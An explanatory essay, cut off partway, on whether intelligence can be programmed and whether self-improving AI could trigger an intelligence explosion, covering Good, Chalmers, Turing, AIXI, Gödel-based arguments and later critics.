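# Can Intelligence Be Programmed, and Can Self-Improving AI Cause an Intelligence Explosion?

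## The explosion argument and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, and progress speeds up until machines far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that academics had mostly ignored it for decades, while discussion continued in popular books, internet forums and workshops outside the universities. It has since become a practical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include academic computer scientists and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urges governments to prepare for one because AI companies now hand much of their own research and development (R&D) to AI systems.

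Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many domains. A system counts as intelligent based on what it does, whether or not it experiences anything.

Some doubters think an intelligence explosion cannot begin because nobody can program a machine that improves itself. Others accept that it could begin, but expect each improvement to take more effort than the last, so that progress slows. These objections apply to different steps of the argument, and they are easy to confuse unless the steps are laid out clearly.

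### Good's argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In numbered form:

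1. People will build a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine will therefore be able to design a better machine than people can, and so a better machine than itself (since people designed it).
4. Each better designer can design a still better designer, by a large enough margin and in a short enough time.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore soon leave human intelligence far behind.

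Good left the fourth step unstated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with the first AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. The first three steps deliver only one improvement, and repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. Those three steps could all be true without an explosion if the second machine could design nothing better than itself, or if every redesign took fifty years.

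### The loop in present-day AI

Good wrote of one machine designing another, but AI development now works somewhat differently. An algorithm is a procedure precise enough for a computer to follow step by step. To build a system that translates sentences or proves theorems, engineers today usually write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a very large set of numbers over many examples and attempts until the outputs improve. They seldom write out the procedure for the task itself. This process of adjustment is called training, and it produces a model. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run them and experiment on them. In practice, "designing a better machine" therefore means finding better algorithms, data or code, or getting more and faster chips.

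Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so a loop can exist without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools. They think AI may differ in how much it would contribute to its own successors, because each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work as AI systems take over more research tasks.

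Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter notion. It means progress whose growth rate keeps rising through the loop alone, while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. These inputs must stay fixed because a company that buys ten times as many chips may well make faster progress whether or not the loop contributes. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability, and take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

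Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently, and some disagreements about its likelihood are probably disagreements about the definition. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gave interviewees a definition in which AI capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human intervention. In exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the last, so a process could meet the growth condition in the second definition without accelerating in the strict sense of a rising growth rate.

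### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent would have to name the step they reject. The reconstruction uses three levels of ability. "AI" in this special sense is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

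1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI before long.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are deliberately more cautious than the forecasts of the idea's advocates (Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000). Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness. The qualification repairs a small gap in Good's version, in which he inferred what would happen from what a machine *could* design.

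Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a simulation that reproduces roughly human behaviour would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers requires an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because nobody can adjust it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a better emulation is a more faithful copy, and past some point greater fidelity adds no intelligence. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are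 more promising, because someone can nearly always improve the program or run the learning process further. An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither reply very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had only just reached the upper limit.

Amplification relies on the same step that Good left unstated. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation still improves on the last,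 but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Given any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, one can almost certainly construct another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The thesis is therefore meaningful only for scales that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

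The argument so far does not establish when an explosion would happen. To conclude that it would happen soon, Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than human brains. In a more extreme version, the "speed explosion", AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Because the designers run on these computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series adds up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. It is physically impossible as a literal outcome, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes it will happen. Good's argument does not need it, since it only requires machines to far exceed human ability, which takes a finite amount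 of growth.

### The objection that the process cannot start

Critics usually raise this objection in pieces, and the pieces add up to four requirements. To begin the process, people would need:

- enough programming skill to create the first machine;
- enough computing power to run it;
- a full understanding of human consciousness;
- a kind of intelligence that can be programmed at all.

All four bear mainly on Chalmers's equivalence premise and the first step of Good's argument. If any one of them is both necessary and unattainable, the first machine cannot be built and the later steps do not apply.

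Whether something is necessary and whether it is out of reach are separate questions, though, and the four items differ in which one is in doubt. The process plainly needs some programming skill and some compute, so the dispute there is about how much it needs and whether people can supply it. A full understanding of consciousness would be very hard to achieve, but it is unclear whether a builder needs one. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. That is a much weaker requirement than full understanding, and thought is not the same thing as consciousness. Chalmers's appeal to evolution also weakens the case for the requirement, because natural selection produced intelligent animals without understanding anything. The last item is the claim that no program can be intelligent, even in principle. If that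 is true, the programmers' skill and the speed of their computers hardly matter.

### The objection that growth will slow

People who raise the second objection can accept that human-level AI will exist, and even that it will improve on itself for a while. They reject the amplification premise, specifically the proportionality thesis. Chalmers makes a similar division between two obstacles, "failure of takeoff" and "diminishing returns", and considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

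Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research needs compute for experiments and data for training, and either may run short. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. And some steps, such as a long training run, take time. The first objection also concerns compute, but as a threshold that people must cross once. A shortage of compute could still slow the loop long after that.

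Even if the second objection is right, AI need not stall near the human level, because growth without acceleration would still take it far past human ability given enough time. Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

The two objections are independent. Suppose a machine can do the work of a good scientist or lawyer, but its best efforts at AI research produce successors only slightly better than itself. The first objection has failed, because the machine is intelligent, but there is no explosion. The first objection could also be right without ruling out an explosion. Chalmers notes that the recursive path need not start at the human level, and could start from a system with far less overall intelligence that was still able to improve itself. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called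 intelligence. It can apply to any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, provided that other important abilities, such as doing science, rise along with it. So someone who proved that no program will ever have a humanlike mind would not have shown that programs cannot keep getting better at writing programs.

Some sceptics make neither objection. In *Robots and AI at work* (2018), Martin Upchurch, a scholar of employment relations, doubts runaway change on social grounds. He argues that because people design technology, shape its use and sometimes resist it, we should expect spurts of change rather than an unstoppable process. He also calls past predictions of an emerging singularity "false dawns". In Chalmers's scheme, such resistance is a defeater, and Chalmers thinks that a lack of will, or active prevention, is the most likely thing to stop an explosion.

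### How AI researchers have judged the argument

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 responded. One question concerned the explosion argument. In the wording that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives for a later round, the argument is roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI. Of those who answered the question in 2016, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct (17% and 12%), 21% called the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely (24% and 26%).

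The question's premise is that AI systems already do nearly all the research, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" was doubting the acceleration. The survey figures are therefore evidence only about support for the second objection. Other answers suggest that the doubts were largely about speed. The median respondent in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

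These opinions are now mainly of historical interest. The same survey asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and the median estimates ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Ten years later, Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI R&D work within a few years. Yet the median verdict on the explosion argument stayed in the "about even" band in all three surveys that *Thousands of AI Authors* compares.

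Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, while 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. The exact numbers mean little because the sample was small and not random (182 people were invited, and the interviewers sought out contrarians). Still, the wide gap suggests that far more of these researchers doubted explosive growth than doubted that recursive self-improvement was possible.

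## What it means to program intelligence

One requirement in the objection that the process cannot start is a kind of intelligence that can be programmed. "Intelligence can be programmed" could mean any of these:

1. People can write out the rules of intelligent behaviour by hand.
2. Some program would behave intelligently, whether or not anybody ever finds it.
3. People can write a program that produces an intelligent program, through learning or some other kind of search.

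People could show that an intelligent program exists either by writing its rules by hand or by finding it through machine learning. But such a program could also exist without anyone being able to find it. People could find one through machine learning even if they could never have written its rules, and AI development has turned out roughly this way. Much of the scepticism about programming intelligence applies only to hand-written rules.

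### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Her own example was a set of instructions for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. She noted that the same twenty-five instruction cards would produce every number in the sequence. Someone could write those cards without knowing the hundredth Bernoulli number. Her remark therefore allows the engine to produce results that people don't already know, as long as they can specify the procedure.

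Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied in 1950 that Lovelace had seen no evidence that the machine could think for itself, but had not shown that it couldn't. The Analytical Engine was also a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could too, given the right program. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that people expect otherwise only if they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number.

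Somebody still has to specify the procedure, and Turing estimated how much work that would take. He guessed that a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage could pass for a person at least three times in ten after five minutes of typed questioning. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought a faster method was desirable.

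Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. The teaching would include rewards and punishments but could not rely on them alone, because they give the pupil very little information.

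Turing proposed that a machine could learn by keeping its rules for learning fixed while changing other, more temporary rules. This was his answer to the objection that a machine changing its own rules seems contradictory, because those rules should describe everything it will ever do. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so Turing thought it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

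### What happened to hand-written rules

For several decades, much of AI research took the direct route instead. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation, wrote programs that manipulated symbols standing for facts and goals, whereas earlier programs had mostly calculated with numbers. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, mentions a 1956 program that proved theorems of logic. For one theorem, it found a more elegant proof than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published.

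The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of this approach. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) granted that programs of this kind could display aspects of intelligence, but attributed their failure to what he called the commonsense knowledge problem. In his view, people cope with the everyday world through skill, much of it unconscious, rather than by consulting a theory of it. Writing down such a theory would require basic facts whose meaning does not depend on context, and Dreyfus thought there were none. For example, the driving rule "Stop at a red light" does not cover a fault that turns on red and green together. A second rule can cover the fault, but it will also need exceptions, such as when a police officer is waving cars through, and those exceptions will need exceptions of their own.

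The faulty traffic light is Turing's example, and he agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People may obey such laws without having a complete set of rules of conduct, and if they do obey them, they are machines of some sort. So even if Dreyfus is right that nobody can write the rules down, a machine might still do everything people do. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism, just not one that works by applying rules to symbols.

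Expert systems were the main practical test of hand-written rules. Engineers build them by interviewing specialists and encoding what they know as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, and outside assessors rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's own specialists. MIRI credits expert systems with surpassing human skill at a wide range of tasks by the late 1990s. That seems fair for narrow tasks with a settled vocabulary. But MYCIN was useless outside its field, and nobody made such a system generally competent by adding rules. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the most determined attempt to write down common sense. It accumulated millions of hand-written statements without producing a generally intelligent machine.

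This is good evidence that writing out intelligence by hand is impractical, but it doesn't prove it impossible. Dreyfus argued that neural networks, which learn from examples, would not capture common sense either. That prediction has held up much less well, since networks that learned from large amounts of text now answer everyday questions in ordinary language and write working software.

### A skill that appears nowhere in the code

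A very small example shows how a program can acquire a rule that nobody wrote. Suppose a taxi firm charges a fixed fee plus a price per kilometre. A programmer knows neither figure but has three receipts: €5.50 for 1 km, €7.00 for 2 km and €8.50 for 3 km. The model is a formula with two adjustable numbers, fare = *w* × distance + *b*. Both numbers start at zero, and this code adjusts them:

```
w, b = 0.0, 0.0
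for _ in range(200):
    for distance, fare in receipts:
        error = w * distance + b - fare
        w -= 0.1 * error * distance
        b -= 0.1 * error
```

For each receipt, the code computes the error, which is the model's fare minus the real one. It then moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the squared error. That direction comes from calculus. The slope of half the squared error is error × distance for *w* and the error itself for *b*. The 0.1 sets the size of the step.

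On the first receipt the model predicts €0, so the error is −5.5 and *w* and *b* both rise to 0.55. On the second it predicts €1.65, which is €5.35 too low, so *w* rises to 1.62 and *b* to 1.085. After the third receipt they are about 2.39 and 1.34, still a poor guess at the tariff. After the loop has gone through the receipts 200 times, *w* is within a thousandth of 1.5 and *b* is within a thousandth of 4. The model now predicts about €19 for a 10 km ride, a distance not on any receipt.

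Neither 1.5 nor 4 appears in the code, or on the receipts. Given another firm's receipts, the same code would find another firm's tariff.

The programmer did supply quite a lot:

- **The objective**, which was to make the squared error small.
- **The data**, which were the receipts.
- **The architecture**, meaning the form of the model, which was a straight line. No amount of training could teach this model a night surcharge, because it has no input for the time of day.

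The programmer also chose the method of adjustment and the step size. Today's large models have billions of adjustable numbers and far more elaborate designs, but programmers still make much the same kinds of choices and the training procedure still sets the numbers. A common objective for a language model is to predict the next piece of a text. The main difference is that nobody knows how to write out by hand the rules for translating a novel or recognising a face, whereas anyone could have worked out the taxi tariff with a pencil.

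Whether the programmer "programmed" the tariff depends on how the word is used. The trained model is certainly a program, since a computer runs it step by step from a finite set of instructions and numbers. People, moreover, produced it deliberately by writing code, but they did not write the rule it follows. Reserving the word "programmed" for rules that people write themselves would not affect the explosion argument, which depends on what a machine can do, not on who wrote its rules.

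*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins as arguing that intelligence "isn't a matter of writing software", because intelligent machines, like people, will need training in particular fields, and training takes time. Hawkins rejects the idea that intelligence can be written by hand but assumes that machines can learn, so his objection concerns how fast AI could improve, not whether people can create it. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that many copies of a machine could learn at once and share what each had learned.

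### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

The taxi example shows that code can find a rule its author did not know, but not that an intelligent program exists. People sometimes try to settle that question with the Church–Turing thesis, a central claim in the theory of what step-by-step methods can do.

The thesis is about "effective" methods. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives, an effective method:

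- consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- produces its result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake;
- is something a person could in principle carry out with only paper and pencil;
- demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed list of instructions. According to the thesis, if there is an effective method for calculating the values of a mathematical function, some Turing machine can compute that function. In 1936, Alonzo Church independently made a proposal that looked very different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape. Almost every modern computer follows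 that basic design.

The condition that no step must require ingenuity applies to whoever carries out the steps, so the result can still be intelligent. A clerk who had never heard of chess could work through a chess program with pencil and paper and eventually arrive at the same strong moves as the computer.

The thesis also doesn't prove that the mind is a program. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and the thesis concerns what such a person could do. *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, a post on a philosophy blog, emphasises that the thesis leaves open which physical systems carry out computations. The fallacy, named by the philosopher Jack Copeland, is to infer from the thesis that computation explains the mind. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) examines the most prominent arguments that make this inference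 and concludes that they are unsound. Piccinini considers it an empirical question whether inner computations explain mental capacities.

The thesis supports the claim that if there is an exact step-by-step method for behaving intelligently, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can carry it out. It does not establish whether such a method exists, and some philosophers and mathematicians have offered proofs that none does.

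### AIXI, an exact definition that nobody can run

One might hope to settle the matter by defining intelligence exactly and then programming the definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has supplied a definition, a theoretical agent called AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from the observation that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car, because it is hard even to state the driving problem exactly. AIXI is his proposal for an exact statement of the whole AI problem. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line definition, which is easier to read in two parts:

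$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\, W, \qquad W = \sum_{q \text{ that fits}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI interacts with its environment for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $W$ is the total weight of all the programs that would respond to AIXI's actions with a given series of observations and rewards. A program's weight halves with each extra bit, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI learns by discarding programs that its experience has contradicted. It plans using the alternating maxima and sums. The maxima select its best action at every future cycle, and the sums average over what the environment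 might do next.

No finite amount of computing power would be enough to run AIXI, so MIRI understates the problem when it writes that AIXI would need more than all the matter in the universe can provide. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Then an environment could contain a copy of that program, give no reward as long as the agent does exactly what the copy does, and give full reward forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight. As AIXI continues to receive no reward there, the reward it expects falls towards zero and eventually drops below that weight. But the expected value of doing something different is at least equal to the weight, since it would bring full reward if this environment is the real one. AIXI by definition takes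 the action with the highest expected value, so it would do something different from the copy, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Weaker notions of computability help only somewhat. Hutter had called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and would eventually get it right, although nobody could tell when. Leike and Hutter showed that the standard version is not limit-computable, but that a modified version is if it only has to come within a small margin of the best possible result. Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each a time limit *t*. Its computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, so a limit of 1,000 bits, enough for about one sentence of text, requires more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Much rougher approximations have been run. One learned noughts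 and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

AIXI also illustrates how a program can exist when there is no general way to find it. Leike and Hutter note that an agent with a fixed lifetime has only finitely many possible policies, so a finite program could contain the best one as a table listing what to do after every possible history. But no single program can compute the right table for every lifetime. The tables are also enormous, with more than 10³⁰ entries for a lifetime of 100 cycles and two possible inputs per cycle. The claim that an intelligent program exists is nearly trivial in this sense, and it becomes interesting only if it means a program small and fast enough for a computer that people could build.

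None of this counts against ordinary intelligent programs, because a program can be intelligent without matching AIXI. People fall far short of AIXI, and they can still design machines. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another, and most of those environments are nothing like Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents starting with knowledge of our world do better in it.

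### Which claim the explosion argument needs

Good's argument requires people to build a machine that can design better machines. They could write its rules themselves or get them by training, so the argument survives even if Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. At least for AI that runs on computers, people must be able to write code that produces a sufficiently capable program. It isn't enough for such a program to exist in principle, since a lookup table that nobody can fill in cannot start an intelligence explosion.

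In later rounds of improvement, a trained system could also train a successor the way its human designers trained it, without understanding its own billions of numbers.

MIRI replies to critics such as Dreyfus that an intelligence explosion does not require the AI to be a classical computational system. A machine that relied on some physical process no program can reproduce could also start one, provided people could build it and it could design better machines. But the AI systems companies now use for research are programs, so a sound proof that no program can match human intelligence would still badly weaken the case for an explosion that begins with them.

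## Arguments that intelligence cannot be computed

To prove that no program can match human intelligence, one has to find something that people do and programs can't. Critics have proposed mathematical insight, the behaviour of a system as complex as the brain, and the ability to notice what matters in a new situation. Others accept that a suitable program may exist but argue that nobody could find it by training on data. While these arguments concern what machines can do, John Searle and Mark Bishop argue that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Their claim doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends only on behaviour.

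### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules yields every truth of arithmetic. His theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, all exact enough for a machine to check any proof. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. Suppose F contained a proof of G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and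 G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. If a mathematician's mind worked like a program, some formal system F would prove exactly those arithmetical sentences that the mathematician can establish.
2. F would be consistent and would include basic arithmetic.
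3. By Gödel's theorem, F could not prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot prove. This contradicts the first step, so the mind does not work like a program.

The trouble is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional as well as any mathematician can. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. It is especially damaging because F would have to capture everything the mathematician could ever establish about arithmetic, and if the brain does run a program, it is presumably too large for anyone to read through and certify as consistent.

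Mathematicians also have a mixed record of judging consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that follows from them. People may simply be inconsistent. Lucas objected that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, while people don't believe everything. But a system does that only if it keeps applying its rules after reaching a contradiction. A program could instead revise the offending axiom, as Frege tried to do. Turing had already observed in 1947 that theorems of this kind constrain only machines that never make mistakes, a standard nobody applies to mathematicians.

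Penrose's 1994 book contains a subtler version. It supposes that mathematicians know their own methods are sound, and that they also know they are themselves equivalent to F. Together these suppositions lead to a contradiction, and Penrose rejects the second. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first supposition leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not mathematicians are machines. If Chalmers is right, the contradiction is not evidence against their being machines.

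Even a successful argument that intelligence cannot be computed would apply only to programs. Penrose attributes insight to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm reproduces, but Chalmers points out that engineers could build an artificial system that uses those processes too.

### Modelling a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the obstacle lies in the brain's physical organisation. They make their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition appeared in 2025. The core of the argument is the same as in the first edition, which the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, took apart premise by premise. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

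1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, let alone anything beyond it.

In the technical sense used here, a system is complex if averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information about it, and if what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no predictive model will fit data on such a system. They apply this to language, because they regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In their view, no distribution exists that could be sampled for adequate language training data.

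Rapaport disputes the claim that emulation is the only route to machine intelligence. In his terms, one system simulates another if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort a list by different methods therefore simulate each other without emulating each other. Simulation is enough for the many AI researchers who only want the job done. They do not even need to simulate a particular person, because human intelligence varies and a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range.

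The premise about prediction is also too demanding. No model can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next spring, yet weather models generate realistic storms. Likewise, a machine can hold a conversation without predicting what a particular person would have said. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

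Landgrebe and Smith's argument also has a logical gap. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, and conclude that modelling them is impossible. Rapaport notes that this conclusion needs a further premise, that no other types of model could exist, which Landgrebe and Smith never establish. They also come close to defining complex systems as those that no model predicts. That definition would make it trivially true that complex systems cannot be modelled, but they would then need to show that the brain is such a system. One of the books they cite on the subject describes complex systems as algorithmic.

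The remaining practical worry is that a system trained on past data may fail when the world changes in ways the data do not reflect. This is a good reason to test such systems in unfamiliar situations, but it does not prove that computing intelligence is mathematically impossible, and people fail in unfamiliar situations too.

### Noticing what matters

Dreyfus thought that the exceptions to everyday rules never run out. Some biologists have built a more general argument on a similar observation. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, begin with affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. One of their examples is an engine block. Manufacturers make it to drive a car, but people can also use it as a paperweight or as the chassis of a tractor, and somebody with a coconut could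 crack it open on one of the corners. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody has already defined for it.
4. So no algorithm can find truly new affordances, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

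*Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends this to everything an organism does. Before an agent can reason, it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem by picking out the few things that matter from countless others. A formal rule for deciding what matters would seem to need a further rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. On this view, organisms avoid the regress because they have to keep themselves alive, so some things matter to them before they reason. Even a bacterium swimming towards sugar can pick out what matters, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no formal system can completely capture this ability.

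The argument depends mainly on its premise about predefined possibilities, which confuses fixed instructions with a fixed list of results. An algorithm can have the first without the second. Twenty-six letters and some punctuation are enough to write every book in English, including those no one has thought of yet. A program that writes text piece by piece can describe a use for an engine block that appears nowhere in its training data, and a robot arm can make any movement its joints allow, whether or not a programmer named that movement. Whether the program finds a *useful* idea depends on how good the program is.

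The regress doesn't separate people from programs either. People stop asking which rule applies because of the way their brains work. Similarly, a trained model needs no further rule because its parameters already give some features of a situation more weight than others. Jaeger and colleagues can still answer that nothing is at stake for such a model, because it does not have to keep itself alive. That may well be true, but a system with nothing at stake could still be very good at designing AI.

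### Whether training could find the program

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij accepts that thinking may be a form of computation. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody could find the right program by training on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take too long.

To make this precise, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that behaves in a roughly human way in new situations. In slightly simplified notation, the program must satisfy

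$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \;\geq\; \Pr[b \in B_s] + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is a new situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and $b$ is a behaviour picked at random from all possible behaviours. Ingenia's program only has to beat random behaviour by a small margin $\varepsilon$.

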